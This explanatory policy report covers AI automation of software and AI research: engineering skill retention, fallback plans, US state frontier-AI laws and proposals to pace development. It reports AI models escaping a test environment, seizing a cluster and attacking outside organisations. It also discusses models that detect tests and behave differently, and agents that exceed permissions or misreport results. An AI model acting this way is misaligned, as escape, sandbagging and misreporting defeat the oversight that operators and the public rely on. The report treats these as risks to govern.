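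Each company also has a reason to leave the training to others. Beginners used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing simple tasks, but an agent now does those tasks for less, and rivals can hire the beginners once they are skilled. Governments already help spread training costs in other fields. The US Medicare programme helps pay for hospitals to train new doctors, and Britain charges large employers a levy that funds apprenticeships. A similar scheme for engineers who maintain critical software would be reasonable, provided that funding depended on trainees passing a practical test and not just on their enrolling in a course.

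Alenezi, reviewing 48 studies, argues that universities can no longer treat writing code as the main sign of competence, and proposes a curriculum that includes specification, critical evaluation and directing agents. That goal seems right, but newcomers probably still need to write and debug code by hand first. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people with an AI assistant fell furthest behind the others on debugging. Employers could also give newcomers the logs from old outages, as they looked at the time, and have them work out the cause before reading the answer.

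### How pilots stay in practice

Airlines have worked for decades on the problem Bainbridge described, in which operators take over only when the automation fails. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US aviation regulator advised airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights when conditions suit it. Pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators, and under traditional US rules airline captains take a check or a training session about every six months.

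In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation to test which skills fade. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

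If software engineers lose skills the way pilots do, they will remember how to write code long after they have become slow at working out why a system is failing, so drills should focus on diagnosis. Engineers also have a reason to practise more often than pilots. An aircraft's controls stay much the same for decades, but agents may change a payment service every day, so engineers need current knowledge of the service as well as general skill.

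### Losing the supplier's model

A company can lose access to its AI without any technical failure. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. AI developers also retire old models and raise prices. They may have to withdraw a model overnight if they discover that it is dangerous, so stricter safety rules for developers make a fallback more important for their customers.

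A contract with a second supplier helps only if the second model can do the work. Companies tune their agents' instructions and tools to one model, and a different model may not work well with them. The payment operator could keep 100 past changes with known good results and have the second model redo them every quarter. If it gets 90 right, its true success rate on such work is probably between 83% and 94%. The operator could also keep a copy of an open-weight model to run on its own machines. No supplier could withdraw that copy or change its price, though the model may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

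A tested alternative also limits price rises. Suppose an operator pays $1 million a year for agents that replaced engineers who cost $6 million. A supplier with no competitor could raise its price almost sixfold before rehiring engineers became cheaper, and by then the operator might not be able to find them. If a second model could do the same work for $1.5 million, the first supplier couldn't raise its price by much more than half.

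The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for outside technology services that support critical functions, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. A firm whose agents maintain its payment software should assume that these requirements cover the model the agents run on.

### A readiness plan for a payment operator

The plan below is for the operator with 12 qualified engineers and two suppliers. It names one person to make each decision, so nobody has to look for someone to give permission at night.

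| Trigger | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions or misreports a result | Engineer on call | Cuts off the agent's access at once; people read every change it released in the past week |
| The main model is unavailable for four hours | Engineer on call | Stops all releases except urgent repairs |
| The main model is unavailable for two days, or its supplier announces its withdrawal | Head of engineering | Moves the work to the second model; a person approves every change for the first month |
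| The supplier raises its price by half | Finance director | Moves to the second model or drops the least valuable work |
| Fewer than nine engineers pass the repair drill | Chief executive | Starts hiring and gives agents no more core work until the number recovers |

In the repair drill, an engineer works without AI to find a fault that a colleague has planted in a copy of the service. Each engineer spends half a day on this twice a year and passes by finding the fault within an hour. Every two weeks, each engineer also makes one real, low-risk repair by hand. Once a quarter, the team works for a day using only the second model.

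Once a year, the team works for a week without any AI. During that week it has to install a critical security patch and rebuild the service from backups on empty machines, and it records all the work that stopped. Some of that work, such as new features, can wait. If security patches stopped, the operator needs more people or simpler software, because it would miss the card industry's one-month limit for installing them whenever it lost its models for a long time.

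The drills and repairs take about 23 days a year per engineer, roughly a tenth of their working time. That is a lot of time, but small next to what a company saves when agents do most of its work. Setting the plan's numbers in advance matters more than their exact values, because managers in a crisis will be tempted to wait another day.

A hospital can't stop admitting patients while engineers look for a fault, so its plan has to start with how the wards will work without the software. The senior clinician on duty should have the authority to switch to paper, for example when drug records have been unavailable for 15 minutes or when two patients' records look wrong. Wrong records are more dangerous than missing ones because staff may act on them. A separate computer that no AI agent can access should print each ward's current prescriptions every few hours. Each ward should also work one shift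 on paper every quarter. After a cyberattack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center went without its electronic records for about four weeks and had to teach younger doctors to use paper.

Most hospitals buy their software, so the engineers who can repair it work for the supplier. A hospital can require the supplier to run repair drills and share the results. It can also have a third party hold a copy of the code in case the supplier fails, but the copy will be little help if only the supplier's AI agents have ever understood it.

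### What California, New York and Illinois require

Hospitals and payment operators can't find out for themselves how fast AI developers are automating their own work, or whether a new model is safe. Three U.S. states have passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose some of this information. The laws' main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

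| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous reporting process |
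| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what the developer does if it could. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the California law, shows that the framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

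The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires an outside audit. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. New York's bill originally required outside auditors too, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's financial regulator can still consider additional reporting rules. In Illinois, employees who use the anonymous process must receive monthly updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

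Both the forecasters' dates and the state deadlines fall within a short period.

| Date | State laws | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect | |
| During 2027 | | The AI Futures Project's November update expects a Superhuman AI Researcher |
| November 2027 | | Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder |
| January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin | |
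| January 2029 | Illinois officials' first yearly summary of incidents is due | |
| January 2030 | | Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder |

The Illinois audit deadline was originally 2027. CNHI, an American newspaper group, reports that amendments moved it to 2028 after recommendations and requests from a state agency, an advocacy group, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. If the November forecast is right, the first audits will examine companies that have already automated their research, but Illinois will have two years of audits to learn from before the Automated Coder arrives if the later forecasts are right.

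### What the state laws leave out

California and Illinois generally count an incident as critical only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Aviation learns a great deal from near misses, which pilots have reported confidentially to a NASA-run system since the 1970s. If the law requires AI companies to report only incidents that cause injury, regulators will miss most of the information that near misses provide.

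The narrow definition was a political compromise. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, legislators made concessions that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made the assessments of internal models confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in $1 million about every five minutes, so the fine is unlikely to influence a decision about a major model.

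None of the three laws requires a developer to disclose how much of its research AI does. Anthropic chose to disclose some of this information. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to a letter quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). The letter came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

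IFP wants developers to publish more of this kind of information, including how often people review each type of task, how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It recommends leaving this voluntary and limiting legal duties to risk management. That looks too trusting, given how much evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. A law could instead require confidential figures every quarter and a public summary some months later, when the information would be less useful to competitors.

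The Illinois audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. The developer sets its own risk thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds could follow them and pass. The auditor would still catch a company that promised safeguards and didn't build them.

The laws' main provisions also do not let an official stop a developer from training or using a model because it is too dangerous. Illinois comes closest. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but it can meet those requirements however risky its model is.

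### Thresholds that leave time to act

A capability threshold is a commitment to take certain steps once AI reaches a stated level. It has to come early enough for the developer to finish those steps, just as the payment operator has to start hiring at nine engineers rather than six. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the safeguards take *L* months to build, then

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(L/d)

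Suppose safeguards must be ready at Kokotajlo's August level for the Automated Coder, an uplift of 20x, which is an extra speed of 19 (the uplift minus one). If the safeguards take nine months to prepare and the extra speed doubles every five months, work must start when the uplift reaches about 6.5x. If the extra speed doubles every 3.5 months, work must start at about 4.2x. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in April, so on the faster assumption a developer should have started around then. Staff may exaggerate, but if the first step is only to prepare, wasting some money by starting too early is better than facing the danger without a safeguard.

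Tests of the model itself may also be a poor trigger. Faisal reports that in the AI Security Institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. A model that behaves differently when tested could stay below a threshold it would cross in real use. Developers should therefore also use triggers that are harder for a model to influence, such as the share of research tasks that people no longer review.

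### Proposals to pace or pause development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of the month (Nolan, 2026), but it didn't define pacing. IFP proposes a conditional version, in which experts first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or wider use of existing AI. Under this proposal, capabilities could still improve much faster than they do now.

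The AI Futures Project wants a longer delay, and its *AI 2040: Plan A* would put off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), describes the plan as a proposal rather than a prediction, with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could verify this by monitoring the large data centres that hold nearly all the relevant computing power. Kokotajlo thinks this plan or something like it has a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and that if it did, there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

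Companies would still need to make the preparations above under Plan A. Its main pause would begin once AI outperforms top experts at virtually every task, and such an AI could almost certainly maintain a payment service. The plan would allow time to learn how to control these systems, but software engineering could change completely before the pause began.

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues called for a quicker response, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They believe companies are not on track to make an automated researcher that reliably does what people intend. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a treaty that would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They admit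 that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet and that better AI methods could make it less effective.

Britain's proposal has a government behind it but is much less specific. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

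- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham tells a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the AI companies. That would go beyond Illinois's yearly audit, because an expert on site could see a problem the week it arose. But the four guardrails include no thresholds, penalties or power to pause, and the first assumes an ability that people may not have. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant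 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. These should show whether the compact will add anything to what developers already do.

### Objections to slowing down

Rules written too early may regulate the wrong thing. All three state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a better training method could produce a dangerous model below the limit. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. CNHI reports that the trade group TechNet objected to Illinois having private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This is a fair criticism of the first audits, but auditors and regulators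 can't develop good standards until they have examined some companies. Fixed technical limits are more likely to regulate the wrong thing than reporting duties are, because a duty to report what went wrong depends on fewer assumptions about how future AI will work.

Slowing down also delays benefits. If automated research would bring a cure a year sooner, a year's pause would mean that some people die waiting for it. IFP replies that companies could use the computing power they saved to run existing AI, which would bring other benefits sooner. That reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, because some discoveries may need stronger models. Whether a pause is worth the delay depends on how much it would lower the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

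Competition with China most limits what one government can do. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up. Lifland and colleagues answer that racing doesn't secure the lead either, because China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the model itself. IFP proposes tightening controls on chip exports to lengthen the American lead, while using talks with China to prepare joint guidelines. These aims partly conflict, since China has less reason to accept inspections from a country that is trying to hold it back. Any agreement would also depend on verification technology that still needs much development.

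Finally, pacing could put too much power in a few hands. A government that can halt AI research could use that power against its critics or to protect favoured companies, and established developers can afford compliance costs that newcomers can't. But unregulated automation could also concentrate power, if one company kept for itself a model far stronger than any on sale. Plan A proposes that each country regulate its own companies, which avoids a single world regulator but doesn't stop a government from abusing its power at home. Published criteria, time limits on emergency powers and court review would help prevent such abuse.

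### Measures worth taking even if automation is decades away

IFP proposes that early policies should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers never arrive. The same standard works for companies. Repair drills, tested backups and a second supplier protect a payment operator against ransomware and ordinary cloud failures, whether people or AI write its code. Training beginners is useful if AI progress stalls, because the company will then need them more. A record of which changes caused faults improves any software team, and without one a company can't tell how much work it could safely give to agents.

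The best candidates for governments to prepare in advance are near-miss reporting, whistleblower protection and enough expert staff. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The $84 million is less than a thousandth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, and the staff would help judge cyberattacks and ordinary product failures as well as automated research.

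Research on verification is also worth doing even if the forecasts for 2027 are wrong. Governments may never agree to limit AI development, but if they ever want to, they will need reliable ways to check what a data centre is doing, and those could take years to build. The case for a binding limit on training depends much more on the forecasts, because a limit would impose large costs even if the danger turned out to be remote.
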